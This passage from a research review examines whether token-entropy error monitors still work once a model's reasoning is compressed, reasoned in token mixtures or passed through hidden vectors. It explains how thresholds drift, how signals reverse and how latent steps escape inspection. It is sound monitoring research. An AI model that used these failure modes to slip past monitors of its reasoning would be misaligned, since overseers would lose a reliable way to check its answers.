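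Entropy was no better than chance for choosing which whole sentences to keep. Keeping the highest-entropy sentences, which is Li and colleagues' strategy, beat random selection by 0.01 or more in only three of 36 combinations of model and dataset. On AIME 2025, it did worse than random selection for all six models, by 0.06 to 0.08. Results from keeping the lowest-entropy sentences ranged from 0.02 better than random to 0.14 worse.

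Random selection may do well partly because finished chains repeat their answers, in which case the test partly measures repetition. If ten sentences state the answer, a random half of the sentences will leave out all ten only about one time in a thousand.

When single tokens were selected, keeping those with low entropy at first seemed to work better. With the Qwen models and the smaller Gemma model, keeping the lowest-entropy tokens clearly beat random selection on AIME, though not on the logic puzzles. The team suspected that digits explained this advantage, since they have low entropy and carry much of the content of a maths solution.

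Bare digits are hard to read without the text around them, so the researchers also ran each model over the full chain, saved its hidden states, and copied them into the kept positions. The table shows the average share of an AIME 2025 chain that the six models needed to keep 90% of their full accuracy.

| Tokens kept first | Text only | With original hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73% | 32% |
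| Lowest entropy | 47% | 22% |
| Lowest entropy, no numbers | Not reached | 70% |
| Numbers | Not reached | 9% |
| Highest entropy | 93% | 78% |

With the original hidden states restored, keeping the numbers worked best, and keeping low-entropy tokens other than numbers worked worse than keeping random ones. This is good evidence that the content of the tokens mattered, not the model's certainty about them. The result doesn't show that the model could do without the rest of the chain, because the hidden state at a digit can carry information from the deleted text before it. On GPQA-Diamond, no strategy beat random selection by more than 0.01 with the hidden states restored.

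These experiments test which parts of the text the answer depends on, not whether entropy detects errors. A sentence can be unnecessary for reaching the answer and still show that the model was unsure.

### Why old thresholds fail

Deleting low-entropy text raises the mean entropy even if the answer stays the same. Suppose a chain has 900 tokens at 0.05 nats and 100 at 1.5 nats:

(900 × 0.05 + 100 × 1.5) / 1,000 = 0.195 nats

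Deleting 800 of the predictable tokens gives:

(100 × 0.05 + 100 × 1.5) / 200 = 0.775 nats

An alarm threshold of 0.4 nats, set using full-length chains, would now flag this response whether or not it is correct. If compression affects every response this way, the alarm will flag all of them.

Resetting the threshold works only if compression preserves the ranking of responses by mean uncertainty. Suppose a wrong response has 880 predictable tokens and 120 uncertain ones, so its mean is 0.224 nats, slightly above the right response's 0.195. If compression cuts both responses to 200 tokens, the wrong response's mean rises to 0.92 and it still looks more suspect than the right one. But if compression deletes only 600 of the wrong response's predictable tokens, its mean is 0.485, and the right response, still cut to 200 tokens, looks more suspect.

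The deletion affects other scoring rules differently. The mean of the 100 most uncertain tokens is 1.5 nats before and after it. A worst-window rule with a 2,048-token window gives the plain mean, because the window covers the whole response. Deleting 800 tokens at random would leave the mean over all tokens at 0.195 on average, so random deletion distorts a monitor's score less than deletion by entropy does.

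The calculation assumes that each remaining token keeps its old entropy. A model trained on pruned chains computes new probabilities in a new context, so the real shift could be larger or smaller.

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) showed the reverse effect in a real model by adding predictable text. They inserted a counting sequence of up to 20,000 tokens before Gemma 4's answers to 24 short factual questions and checked that the answers stayed the same. Mean entropy and mean negative log-likelihood moved towards the filler's low values, while the summed negative log-likelihood kept rising.

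### Training and prompting for terse reasoning

Rewarding short answers can lower entropy instead. In *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained two distilled DeepSeek models by rewarding short, correct responses. The 7B model's responses to MATH problems shrank from 4,181 to 1,078 tokens, while accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.4%. They report that this kind of training lowers entropy and penalises high-entropy connecting words such as "therefore" and "alternatively".

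Their theoretical argument concerns the entropy of the whole output, so it doesn't determine whether the mean per token rises or falls. In the deletion example, total entropy fell from 195 to 155 nats while the mean quadrupled. A developer would have to measure the direction of the shift for each compressed model.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, target high-entropy tokens directly. They find the shortest correct response in each group of samples, then reduce the reward for high-entropy tokens beyond that length in longer correct responses. Across four maths benchmarks, the 7B model's average response length fell from 4,712 to 2,510 tokens, and accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.2%.

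They define "high entropy" as the top 10% of tokens within each response, because a fixed cutoff would stop working as the model grew more confident. A monitor could use the same rule to locate uncertain passages, but not to rank responses by how many tokens it flagged, because it would flag 10% of every response.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues also compared correct responses to the same question. On three benchmarks, mean entropy was 0.03 to 0.07 nats higher in the longer responses than in the shortest. Mean entropy therefore varies partly with verbosity, even among correct responses.

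Compression can also move calculations out of the thinking block. In a case study by Zhu, Gao and colleagues, the compressed model wrote only an outline there and did the calculations in the visible answer. A monitor that scores only the thinking block would miss these calculations and would probably measure higher entropy, because the remaining text has fewer digits.

Prompting a model to be brief doesn't change its weights, but it changes the context behind each token probability, which can affect confidence. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) compares models at different reasoning depths on questions they got wrong at every depth. Because every answer is wrong, calibration error on these questions equals average confidence. It rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude from low to high effort, so more reasoning made the models more confident in their wrong answers. Shorter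 reasoning might reduce this overconfidence, although these figures don't come from token probabilities.

The wording of a model's reasoning may affect its confidence more than the length does. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) links changes in a model's confidence to confidence-related expressions in its reasoning and finds no consistent effect of length. Cutting words like "maybe" could therefore make a model more confident in the same answer.

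### Stopping early

Early stopping removes later tokens without changing the probabilities of those already written. In Zhou and colleagues' data, late tokens were the ones that helped separate right from wrong responses to the same question.

Those tokens often do little for accuracy. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues split a 7B model's MATH-500 reasoning chains into segments at high-entropy transition points, then had the model answer without the final segments. Dropping the last segment removed 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.6%. Dropping the last four removed 67.4% and lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points. The final checks rarely changed the answer, but uncertainty during those checks might still have helped a monitor detect errors.

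Some stopping rules, including the change-point detector described earlier, wait until an interim answer has low entropy. Nearly every response they stop will therefore have low entropy, which leaves little variation for a monitor to use. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that the entropy of sampled answers falls along the chain and ends low whether the final answer is right or wrong. Guan and colleagues suspect that such false confidence makes some methods stop a model before it can correct itself.

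### Losing length as a clue

Compression can also make response length a weaker clue to errors. Braun and colleagues measured how well length alone predicts errors, averaging over four benchmarks:

| Model | AUROC, response length | AUROC, mean entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.701 | 0.683 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.677 | 0.728 |
| Magistral Small | 0.678 | 0.608 |

These figures pool different questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports an AUROC as high as 0.965 for length on AMC problems. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) concludes that much of what confidence-based filtering detects in the chains it studied is length. If a model with compressed reasoning writes about the same amount for every question, the part of the signal that comes from length disappears.

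### Measuring the shift in answer probabilities

Compressing written reasoning can change a model's answer probabilities without changing its accuracy. Suppose a model assigns two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after a full chain of reasoning, but 0.6 and 0.4 after a compressed one. It still picks the first option, but the entropy of its answer roughly doubles, from 0.33 to 0.67 nats.

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues introduced a benchmark of nine tasks for analysing chains of thought, one of which measures this shift. They took partial chains from Qwen3-32B, kept the last five sentences, and chose 3 to 20 earlier sentences to keep with them. They then measured how far the answer probabilities moved from p to q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

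KL = Σ p log(p / q)

It is zero if nothing changes, and 0.23 nats in the example above.

No selection method did particularly well, including having OpenAI's GPT-5.2 choose the sentences. The choice of which one or two sentences to remove could matter as much as removing 95% of the early text. The best single sentence to keep was often at the very start, where the model restates the problem. The effect is probably smaller for typical text, because the team excluded partial chains where deleting all the early sentences made little difference.

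A second task tests whether a monitor can estimate uncertainty without access to the model's token probabilities. At each sentence boundary, the team prompted the model for an interim answer and recorded the entropy over the answer letters. The monitors had to predict this entropy from the text or hidden states up to that point. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

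| Method | R², similar questions | Median R², four other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe (a small trained model that weights hidden states across the text) | 0.42 | −0.88 |
| GPT-5.2, no examples | 0.25 | −1.64 |
| GPT-5.2, a few examples | 0.24 | −2.28 |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 0.15 | Negative |

Two simpler probes had negative scores even on similar questions. The failure on other datasets may be another threshold problem. Mean entropy was about 0.03 nats on one dataset and 0.45 on another. R² penalises predictions on the wrong scale even if they are in the right order. If the true values are 0.02 and 0.04 and a monitor predicts 0.42 and 0.44, it ranks them correctly but its R² is about −1,600. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that methods should learn relative confidence instead of absolute values.

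### The missing before-and-after test

No published study seems to have measured error detection before and after compression in the same model. The closest, *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), compared compressed models with their originals on safety, multilingual accuracy and questions that the supplied text can't answer. After one kind of length training, a 1.5B model recognised 35% to 37% of the unanswerable questions, down from 51%. With the same kind of training, Qwen3-8B went from 76% to between 76% and 79%. These results show that compression can change how a model handles missing information, but they don't show whether its token probabilities still separate right answers from wrong ones.

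The missing experiment would start with one open-weight model and several versions with compressed reasoning: one trained on chains pruned by entropy, one trained with a length reward, one prompted to be brief, and one whose reasoning is stopped early. Each version would answer the same questions many times. Researchers would compare within-question AUROC on questions that every version sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, with response length as a baseline. They would also apply the original model's alarm threshold to each version and count the false alarms.

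Two controls would help explain any change. Training another version on chains pruned at random to the same length would separate the effect of having less text from that of choosing text by entropy. Scoring each response with both the original and the compressed model's weights would show whether the text or the training changed the signal.

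## What do the signals mean when a model reasons in mixtures of tokens?

A model can also save tokens through soft-token reasoning, in which it feeds back mixtures of candidate tokens and picks actual words only when it writes the answer. A monitor can still compute entropy at every step, but there is some evidence that wrong answers come with less uncertainty than right ones in this mode, the opposite of the pattern most monitors rely on.

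### How Soft Thinking works

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, introduced a version that needs no extra training. Each reasoning step has four parts:

1. The model computes a probability for every possible next token.
2. The software discards unlikely tokens, keeps the top few (10 or 15 in the best settings), and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.
3. It averages the embeddings of those tokens, weighted by probability.
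4. It feeds the average back to the model as the next input.

Reasoning ends when the end-of-thinking marker becomes the most likely token. An extra rule, Cold Stop, also ends it when entropy stays below a cutoff for many steps in a row. The cutoffs tested ranged from 0.01 to 0.2 nats, and the run lengths from 128 to 1,024 steps. Once reasoning ends, the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

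Cold Stop exists because models never see mixtures during training and can get stuck repeating themselves. QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 83.3% with Cold Stop and 73.3% without it. A long stretch of very low entropy can therefore mean that the model is stuck rather than that it has solved the problem.

Many of the steps contain a single token rather than a mixture. The software usually keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, so when one token has more than 95%, it is the only one kept, and the step is the same as writing that token. In Wang and colleagues' data on written reasoning from Qwen3-8B, about half of all tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, which requires a leading probability above 99%. If soft reasoning is similar, at least half of its steps are ordinary tokens.

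### A sharp distribution after an unresolved choice

Suppose a model gives "multiply" a probability of 0.6 and "divide" 0.4, for an entropy of 0.67 nats. In written reasoning, the software picks one of them and the later text follows from it. In soft reasoning, the next input is a blend:

0.6 · e(multiply) + 0.4 · e(divide)

where e is a token's embedding. Now suppose that the word "by" would follow either verb with a probability of 0.99. If the model responds to the blend as a weighted average of the two cases, then:

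P(by) ≈ 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.99

Entropy drops to about 0.06 nats, although the choice between multiplying and dividing is still unresolved. Under this linear approximation, the 60/40 split would reappear where multiplying and dividing give different numbers. Zhang, He and colleagues use the same kind of approximation to justify their method, but a neural network isn't linear, so the split may never reappear.

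When a model is given a mixture of tokens, the more likely token usually determines what it predicts next. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined nearly a million steps of QwQ-32B's reasoning on AIME problems. The next-token distribution after a mixture was nearly identical to the distribution after the top token alone, and often almost completely different from the one after the second most likely token. They also built 60/40 mixtures of tokens with different meanings and followed them through the network with the logit lens. Both lines of reasoning were visible in the first two or three layers, but the top token's line dominated after that.

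So the model mostly continues as if it had written "multiply". Repeated written attempts would reveal the split, which makes them a useful check. Soft Thinking loses this check because it makes no random choices while it reasons, so its attempts should mostly follow the same path and agree, whether or not the path is right.

Wu and colleagues restore some variation by adding random noise to the mixing weights. For QwQ-32B, this raised average accuracy over eight benchmarks from 80.1% to 83.0%, compared with 82.4% for ordinary sampling. They did not measure error detection, but the added variation might also make agreement between attempts informative again.

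*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) also found little blending in QwQ-32B. On MATH-500, the mean entropy of the mixing weights was 0.18 nats, about the same as a 96/4 split between two tokens. Entropy at each layer was nearly the same as in written reasoning. Where the mixtures were uncertain, the alternatives were often prepositions or punctuation rather than different ideas. This suggests that uncertainty signals should behave much as they do in written text, but the comparison doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

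### Fewer uncertain steps in wrong answers

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkRouter*, compared the reasoning behind right and wrong answers. They ran Soft Thinking with Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on GPQA-Diamond and on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, with three runs per question. They counted a step as low-confidence if the top token's probability was below a threshold, and tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.95. In most cases, the reasoning behind wrong answers had a smaller share of low-confidence steps than the reasoning behind right ones. The pattern was clearest for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9.

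They hypothesize that this happens because noise accumulates. When no token is very likely, the mixture may combine continuations that don't fit together, and the resulting vector may not represent any sensible idea. Over many steps, the model could then drift towards a poorly supported conclusion and become confident in it. None of their experiments measures the noise directly.

If the pattern is general, a monitor that treats uncertainty as a warning sign would rank these answers the wrong way round.

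### Did the mixtures cause the reversal?

Showing that the latent mode is responsible would require the same measurement on written reasoning from the same models on the same questions. The ThinkRouter paper doesn't include this. It reports accuracy for written runs, but its confidence plots cover only Soft Thinking and its own method.

The missing comparison matters because entropy was already a poor signal for these two models, with a within-question AUROC of about 0.5 in Zhou and colleagues' written responses. With a signal that weak, entropy could be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones on a couple of benchmarks even if the models weren't reasoning in mixtures.

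Sharma and Chopra, however, found that GPT-OSS-20B's wrong written answers had higher mean entropy than its right ones, including on GPQA-Diamond. Like ThinkRouter, they pooled different questions, so this is some evidence for a real reversal. But they used a different signal and averaged it over each response, so this isn't a matched comparison either.

ThinkRouter pools all steps from right answers and all steps from wrong answers, which gives long responses more weight and could matter a lot. With GPT-OSS-20B on GPQA-Diamond, 1.5% of the Soft Thinking runs reached the limit of 32,768 tokens before they finished reasoning. Averaged over all runs, these contributed about 490 tokens per response, or roughly 15% to 19% of the average length of about 2,600 to 3,200 tokens. Their share of the steps in wrong answers must be larger, since a run that never finishes is almost certainly wrong. If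 these runs were stuck repeating themselves, they could have considerably lowered the share of low-confidence steps in wrong answers.

Qwen3-8B has a related problem. Cold Stop ended 20.4% of its runs on GPQA-Diamond and 10.4% on HumanEval, each after at least 256 consecutive steps below 0.01 nats. If most of these runs gave wrong answers, that would help explain why the difference in confidence was largest near the end of the reasoning, but the paper doesn't report how many did. Neither problem affects GPT-OSS-20B on HumanEval, where every run ended normally.

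Another possible explanation for the reversal doesn't involve noise. Wu and colleagues argue that Soft Thinking works much like greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Following the top token at every step reinforces whatever path the model was most confident in, right or wrong. One could test this by comparing sampled text, greedy text and Soft Thinking on the same questions, weighting each response equally. If greedy text shows the same reversal, the mixtures aren't the cause.

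### Two opposite routing rules

Several methods use uncertainty to decide when a model should reason in mixtures of tokens and when it should sample ordinary ones. ThinkRouter samples an ordinary token when the top probability is below a threshold, and uses a mixture otherwise. It tunes the threshold for each model and benchmark by trying six values on 10 questions.

*SwiReasoning* (Shi, Asi and colleagues, 2025) does the reverse. The model switches to mixtures when entropy rises above its level at the last switch, and returns to text when entropy falls below that level. Suppose a stretch of text begins at 0.3 nats and entropy later reaches 0.9. The model switches to mixtures, and 0.9 becomes the new reference. If entropy is 0.2 at the next step, the model returns to text at once. It then has to write a minimum number of tokens, 512 in the best setting, before it can switch again.

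SwiReasoning treats uncertainty as a reason to keep several options open, while ThinkRouter treats it as a reason not to blend them.

ThinkRouter's and SwiReasoning's rules for when to mix tokens conflict less in practice than they seem to. With a threshold of 0.9, ThinkRouter uses a mixture only when one token already has at least 90% of the probability, which is close to writing that token. SwiReasoning blends tokens when the model is uncertain, but entropy spikes are usually brief, so its latent stretches probably last only a few steps. Both methods may therefore leave most of the written reasoning intact.

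Both report higher accuracy than with ordinary sampled text. The table shows the change in percentage points, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. The first two columns of results come from Shi and colleagues, and the last three come from the ThinkRouter paper, which excludes the questions used to choose thresholds.

| Model | Soft Thinking (Shi) | SwiReasoning | Soft Thinking (ThinkRouter paper) | Random routing | ThinkRouter |
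|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.9 | +4.0 | +10.5 | +10.8 | +19.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | −2.4 | +2.4 | +5.2 | +7.3 | +11.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | −3.6 | +2.7 | +7.1 | +7.8 | +12.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Not tested | Not tested | −1.9 | +7.6 | +11.9 |

SwiReasoning's average gains were 1.8 to 3.1 points over wider sets of benchmarks, and ThinkRouter's were only 1.0 to 2.3 points on programming tasks.

The papers disagree about whether Soft Thinking helps. On the same benchmarks, it lowers accuracy for the three Qwen models in one paper and raises it in the other. Wu and colleagues also found it worse than sampling for all three models they tested. Zhang, He and colleagues reported average gains of 1.1 to 2.5 points on maths and science, using the stopping settings that worked best. Differences this large suggest the details of the set-up matter as much as the routing rule.

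Fixed thresholds may be especially fragile in latent modes. *LaTER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) feeds hidden states back into the model instead of token mixtures, and leaves the latent mode when entropy exceeds 7 nats, the entropy of an even choice among about 1,100 tokens. The researchers found that the scale of entropy could differ more than tenfold between problems in the latent phase, but was much more similar in written reasoning. A monitor with one alarm threshold would then respond mainly to which problem the model was working on.

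### Why routing gains don't show error detection

A routing rule can improve accuracy without being useful for detecting errors, because it changes the reasoning, while a monitor has to rank responses that already exist. Suppose a rule switches modes at 5% of the steps in every response, and each switch helps a little. Accuracy goes up, but the switch rate is the same in right and wrong responses, so using that rate to detect errors would give an AUROC of 0.5.

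Random routing on real data supports the same point. The ThinkRouter paper tested a version that flips a coin at each step to choose between a mixture and a sampled token. Without using confidence, this version achieved 55% to 64% of ThinkRouter's gains in the table, and it did slightly better than ThinkRouter on programming tasks with Qwen3-32B. Confidence seems to help on maths and science, but the coin flip isn't a perfect control, because it uses mixtures for half the steps whatever share ThinkRouter uses.

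Some of the gains are also hard to attribute to the mixtures. For Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2025, the chosen threshold was 0.9, so every mixture was at least 90% one token, yet accuracy rose from 25.0% to 51.7%. That test had only 20 problems, and ThinkRouter used the Cold Stop stopping rule while the written baseline did not. A written baseline with Cold Stop would help show where the improvement comes from.

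SwiReasoning also combines several changes. When it switches modes, it blends in the embeddings of the markers that open and close the model's thinking. Blending in too much of the closing marker lowered Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy over five benchmarks from 62.9% to 39.0%. More than 40% of this model's gain over ordinary text also depends on setting the minimum length of a text stretch to 512. The other four lengths that Shi and colleagues tried gave averages of 61.0% to 61.7%, compared with 60.2% for ordinary text.

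Accuracy can improve while the error signal gets worse. As reasoning progressed, the confidence levels of right and wrong responses moved closer together under ThinkRouter than under Soft Thinking. The ThinkRouter paper describes this as a benefit because the model is less likely to become overconfident in a wrong solution. But the smaller gap also makes it harder for a monitor to tell right responses from wrong ones.

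### Switching in models that read images

In *Thinking in Uncertainty*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply nearly the same rule as SwiReasoning to models that answer questions about images. They found that made-up details often follow words such as "because", "however" and "wait", where entropy tends to be high. This fits the usual interpretation of uncertainty as a sign of risk. But Guan and colleagues found that such words account for much of the high entropy in written reasoning generally, so the link doesn't show that entropy can be used to distinguish made-up details from correct ones.

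LEAD also adds a vector that represents visual input at the start of each latent stretch. On MMHalu, a test of hallucination scored from 0 to 6, LEAD improved the score of the 7-billion-parameter model R1-Onevision from 3.52 to 3.80, but only to 3.59 without the visual vector. Across the two models and four benchmarks for which the paper reports this comparison, switching without the vector accounts for between 17% and 56% of the improvement.

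Entropy may be a poor guide here because a model can be uncertain about different things. *Balancing Efficiency and Efficacy* (2026) argues that entropy can't distinguish an ambiguous image from difficult logic, though the two call for different kinds of reasoning. In its tests, routing by entropy cut average reasoning length from 1,961 to 864 steps but improved accuracy only a little. Routing by how the model divides its attention between image and text raised accuracy from 70.7% to 74.7%, with slightly fewer steps.

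## What can be monitored when reasoning passes through hidden vectors?

Continuous-thought models go further than soft-token reasoning by feeding their own hidden states back as input. They don't need next-token probabilities until they start the answer, so a token-level monitor has no token probabilities to use while they reason. Most research on them uses small models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to models with a few billion. Researchers usually study whether people can interpret the hidden steps, not whether a monitor can detect errors.

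### How the models work

A hidden state is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which the output layer normally turns into next-token probabilities. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write the feedback loop as:

hₜ = F(x, e₁, …, eₜ)

eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

Here x is the question, F is the network, hₜ is the final-layer hidden state at the latest position, and g converts hₜ into the next input. After a fixed number of steps, usually six, the software inserts an end-of-thought marker and the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

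The best-studied methods, Coconut and CODI, differ mainly in how they train the model. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its steps and replaces them with hidden vectors one stage at a time, until no written steps are left. Its g leaves the vector unchanged. CODI trains one model to answer both after written reasoning and after hidden steps. An extra loss pulls the model's hidden state just before the answer in hidden mode towards the corresponding state in written mode. CODI's g is a small trained network. SIM-CoT adds a decoder during training that learns to reconstruct each written step from the matching hidden vector.

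These methods are still less accurate than written reasoning on arithmetic. In *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (Yerram, He and Choi, 2026), Llama-3.2-1B scored 61.9% on GSM8K with written reasoning, 54.0% with SIM-CoT and 53.0% with CODI. An earlier result for Coconut was 45.3%. The written chains averaged 27 tokens. On harder problems with chains of about 350 tokens, the best hidden-vector method was only about 40% as accurate as written reasoning. Nearly all the evidence on hidden vectors therefore comes from tasks that need short reasoning.

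### What is left in the answer

A monitor still has the probabilities of the answer tokens. If the model always answers in the form "The answer is 12", only the number is informative, so the monitor may have just one useful probability distribution.

That distribution could contain more of the model's uncertainty than it would after a written chain. In the earlier example, a model's chains split 60/40 between 12 and 15, but each chain ended with a probability of 0.99 for its own answer. Coconut and CODI make no random choices during the hidden steps, so the same question always produces the same vectors. If such a model had the same overall split, it would have to appear in the answer token's distribution, with probabilities of about 0.6 and 0.4 and an entropy of 0.72 nats instead of 0.06.

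However, repeated attempts then add no information. If the answer is one token, every attempt draws it from the same distribution, so the entropy is the same whether the model writes 12 or 15, and its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. The probability of the chosen token differs between the two answers, but it only shows which one the model gives more often.

This argument follows from how the models compute, but it doesn't guarantee that their answer probabilities are informative. A model could arrive at 15 during the hidden steps and then give it a probability of 0.99. No published study seems to compare the AUROC of answer entropy or the logit gap between a continuous-thought model and a matched model that writes its reasoning. Yerram and colleagues already trained both kinds of model from the same base model on the same questions, so a similar study would only have to record the answer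 probabilities too.

### Taking the entropy of a hidden state

The obvious substitute for the lost tokens is to read each hidden state through the logit lens and take the entropy of the result.

*Lapras* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the entropy of written and hidden reasoning in a model that answers questions about time series such as sensor readings. In one example, the written reasoning had low entropy at nearly all of its 140 steps. The hidden reasoning took six steps and averaged 3.1 nats, the entropy of an even choice among about 22 tokens. The paper calls the entropy at hidden steps a "diagnostic readout" because the model emits no token there. It doesn't test whether this entropy is related to wrong answers.

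In ordinary training, the loss compares each next-token distribution with the token that came next. Coconut and CODI apply no such loss at the hidden steps, so there is little reason to assume that the distribution read out at those steps is a sensible prediction. In CODI, the next step receives g(h), a function of the hidden state h, instead of h itself. If g discards some feature of h, that feature can change the entropy of the readout without affecting anything the model does afterwards.

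Low entropy can also come from steps that do almost nothing. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with Coconut on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about made-up categories. A puzzle might state that every dax is a wug and every wug is a blicket, then ask whether Rex the dax is a blicket or a gorple. Readout entropy dropped sharply in the model's last layers, as it does in ordinary language models. But the model scored 99.0% with or without the hidden steps. It seems to have found the answer while reading the question and copied it from step to step.

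High entropy, on the other hand, can mean the hidden steps are working. When the same team trained small models from scratch on a simplified version of the task, the readouts split probability between the correct next category and other candidates. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with its hidden steps and 13.8% without them. An alarm for high entropy would flag the models that were using those steps to search.

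A few methods do train a distribution for the hidden steps. In Yerram and colleagues' C-MTP, the model predicts all the tokens in a short span of reasoning at once, samples as many tokens as the span contains, and feeds back the average of their embeddings. A monitor can read those probabilities, but it needs a different scale for entropy, because even a certain model splits its probability among the span's tokens. If the model is certain that a two-token span contains "3" and "×", it does best to give each a probability of 0.5, which makes the entropy 0.69 nats. For four different tokens, the entropy is 1.39 nats.

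### Do the readouts show the real steps?

The tokens the lens decodes might be useful even if its entropy is not. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) gave grade-school arithmetic problems to GPT-2 models trained with Coconut and CODI, and looked for the known solution in the ten most likely tokens at each hidden step. For the solution 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70, the search started from 70 and checked whether 30 and 40 appeared at earlier steps, then whether the numbers used to compute them appeared earlier still or in the question.

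| | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|
| Solution found, right answers | 93% | 71% |
| Solution found, wrong answers | 36% | 24% |
| Best of five solutions to other problems, right answers | 7% | 2% |

The low rates for other problems' solutions suggest that the matches are not accidental. But the search found solutions less often as problems got longer. For Coconut's right answers, the rate fell from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step problems.

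Part of the contrast between right and wrong answers comes from the method. For a wrong answer, the search could start only if the correct number was among the ten most likely answer tokens. This was true in 46.5% of cases for Coconut and 49.9% for CODI. If the table's percentages cover all wrong answers, the search succeeded in about 77% of those cases for Coconut and 48% for CODI. The models often seem to represent the right calculation but give more weight to a wrong one. The method also needs a known solution, so it can't check answers to new questions.

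Aswal and colleagues found that such patterns can appear without the hidden loop. They trained a control model in the same stages as Coconut but replaced the fed-back vectors with fixed, learned "pause" tokens. On arithmetic, the control's readouts matched intermediate results from the known solutions more often than CODI's did. On ProsQA, its probabilities concentrated on the correct path much as Coconut's did, with the same fall in entropy. A fall in readout entropy therefore isn't good evidence that the model is using its hidden loop to reason towards an answer.

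### When the hidden steps barely affect the answer

A monitor that reads hidden steps is more likely to be useful if the answer depends on them. Aswal and colleagues tested this by removing the steps from trained GPT-2 models:

| Model | ProsQA, with → without steps | GSM8K, with → without steps |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
| Coconut, training stages mixed | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |
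| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |
| Pause-token control | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% |

The hidden steps matter a lot on arithmetic and very little on ProsQA, though in one model they made arithmetic worse. A model could still use steps it doesn't need, so the team also ran each model on two questions and copied hidden states from the first run into the second. On arithmetic, for CODI and both versions of Coconut, copying all the hidden steps restored the first question's output better than copying any other states. On ProsQA, copying the hidden steps had almost no effect.

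This dependence can disappear during training while accuracy improves. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) changed one link in each of 405 ProsQA puzzles to reverse the correct answer, then measured how often a model that had solved the original puzzle switched to the new answer. Between the 11th and 20th passes through the training data, Coconut's accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, but its switch rate fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. CODI hardly ever switched, even early in training. For the versions that did best on validation data, the switch rates were 17% for Coconut, 4% for CODI and 73% for a model that wrote out its reasoning.

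The hidden states lost influence at the same time. Replacing all of them with random noise of the same size almost never changed the answers from late versions of both models. Such a shortcut is a problem for any monitor that reads the hidden steps, because the model can make a mistake that doesn't pass through them.

The question format also affects how much the steps matter. Jin, Yang and Wang trained separate Coconut models on two versions of the same GSM8K problems. Replacing the hidden states had less and less effect during training when the model chose between two answers, but the effect grew and stayed large when the model had to produce the number itself. Replacing the states with noise is therefore a useful check before building a monitor on them, as long as the test uses the same question format as the real task.

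### Disturbing the hidden states

Because the hidden steps involve no random choices, some researchers add noise and check whether the answer changes. The amount of disagreement depends on how much noise they add. Suppose an answer flips when the noise exceeds 1 in some direction. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it flips in about 2% of attempts, and with a standard deviation of 2, in about 31%. Disagreement may still rank questions correctly, since fragile answers flip more often at any noise level. But a 70/30 split between noisy attempts doesn't mean the model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, as it roughly would with ordinary sampling.

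*NoisyCoconut* (Jerge and Evans, 2026) applies the idea to ordinary models without retraining them. The method feeds hidden states back into the model for up to eight steps, adding random noise 20% as large as the hidden state at the first step. The model then writes out its response. The method runs this whole process five times and counts how many answers agree. The AUROCs in the table rank answers by the size of the largest agreeing group. They are calculated from the published counts, which cover 800 or 900 questions per test.

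| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, one undisturbed answer | Share with all five in agreement | Accuracy of those | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 71.0% | 57% | 91.2% | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 39% | 95.2% | 0.87 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GSM8K | 73.5% | 59% | 95.1% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 65.1% | 51% | 87.3% | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MMLU | 54.1% | 36% | 83.5% | 0.71 |
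| GPT-OSS-20B, MMLU | 36.8% | 48% | 39.1% | 0.52 |

Agreement works fairly well in five of the six rows but is close to useless for GPT-OSS-20B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. GPT-OSS-20B gave garbled output with the standard method, so Jerge and Evans fed back its first-layer state instead of its last.

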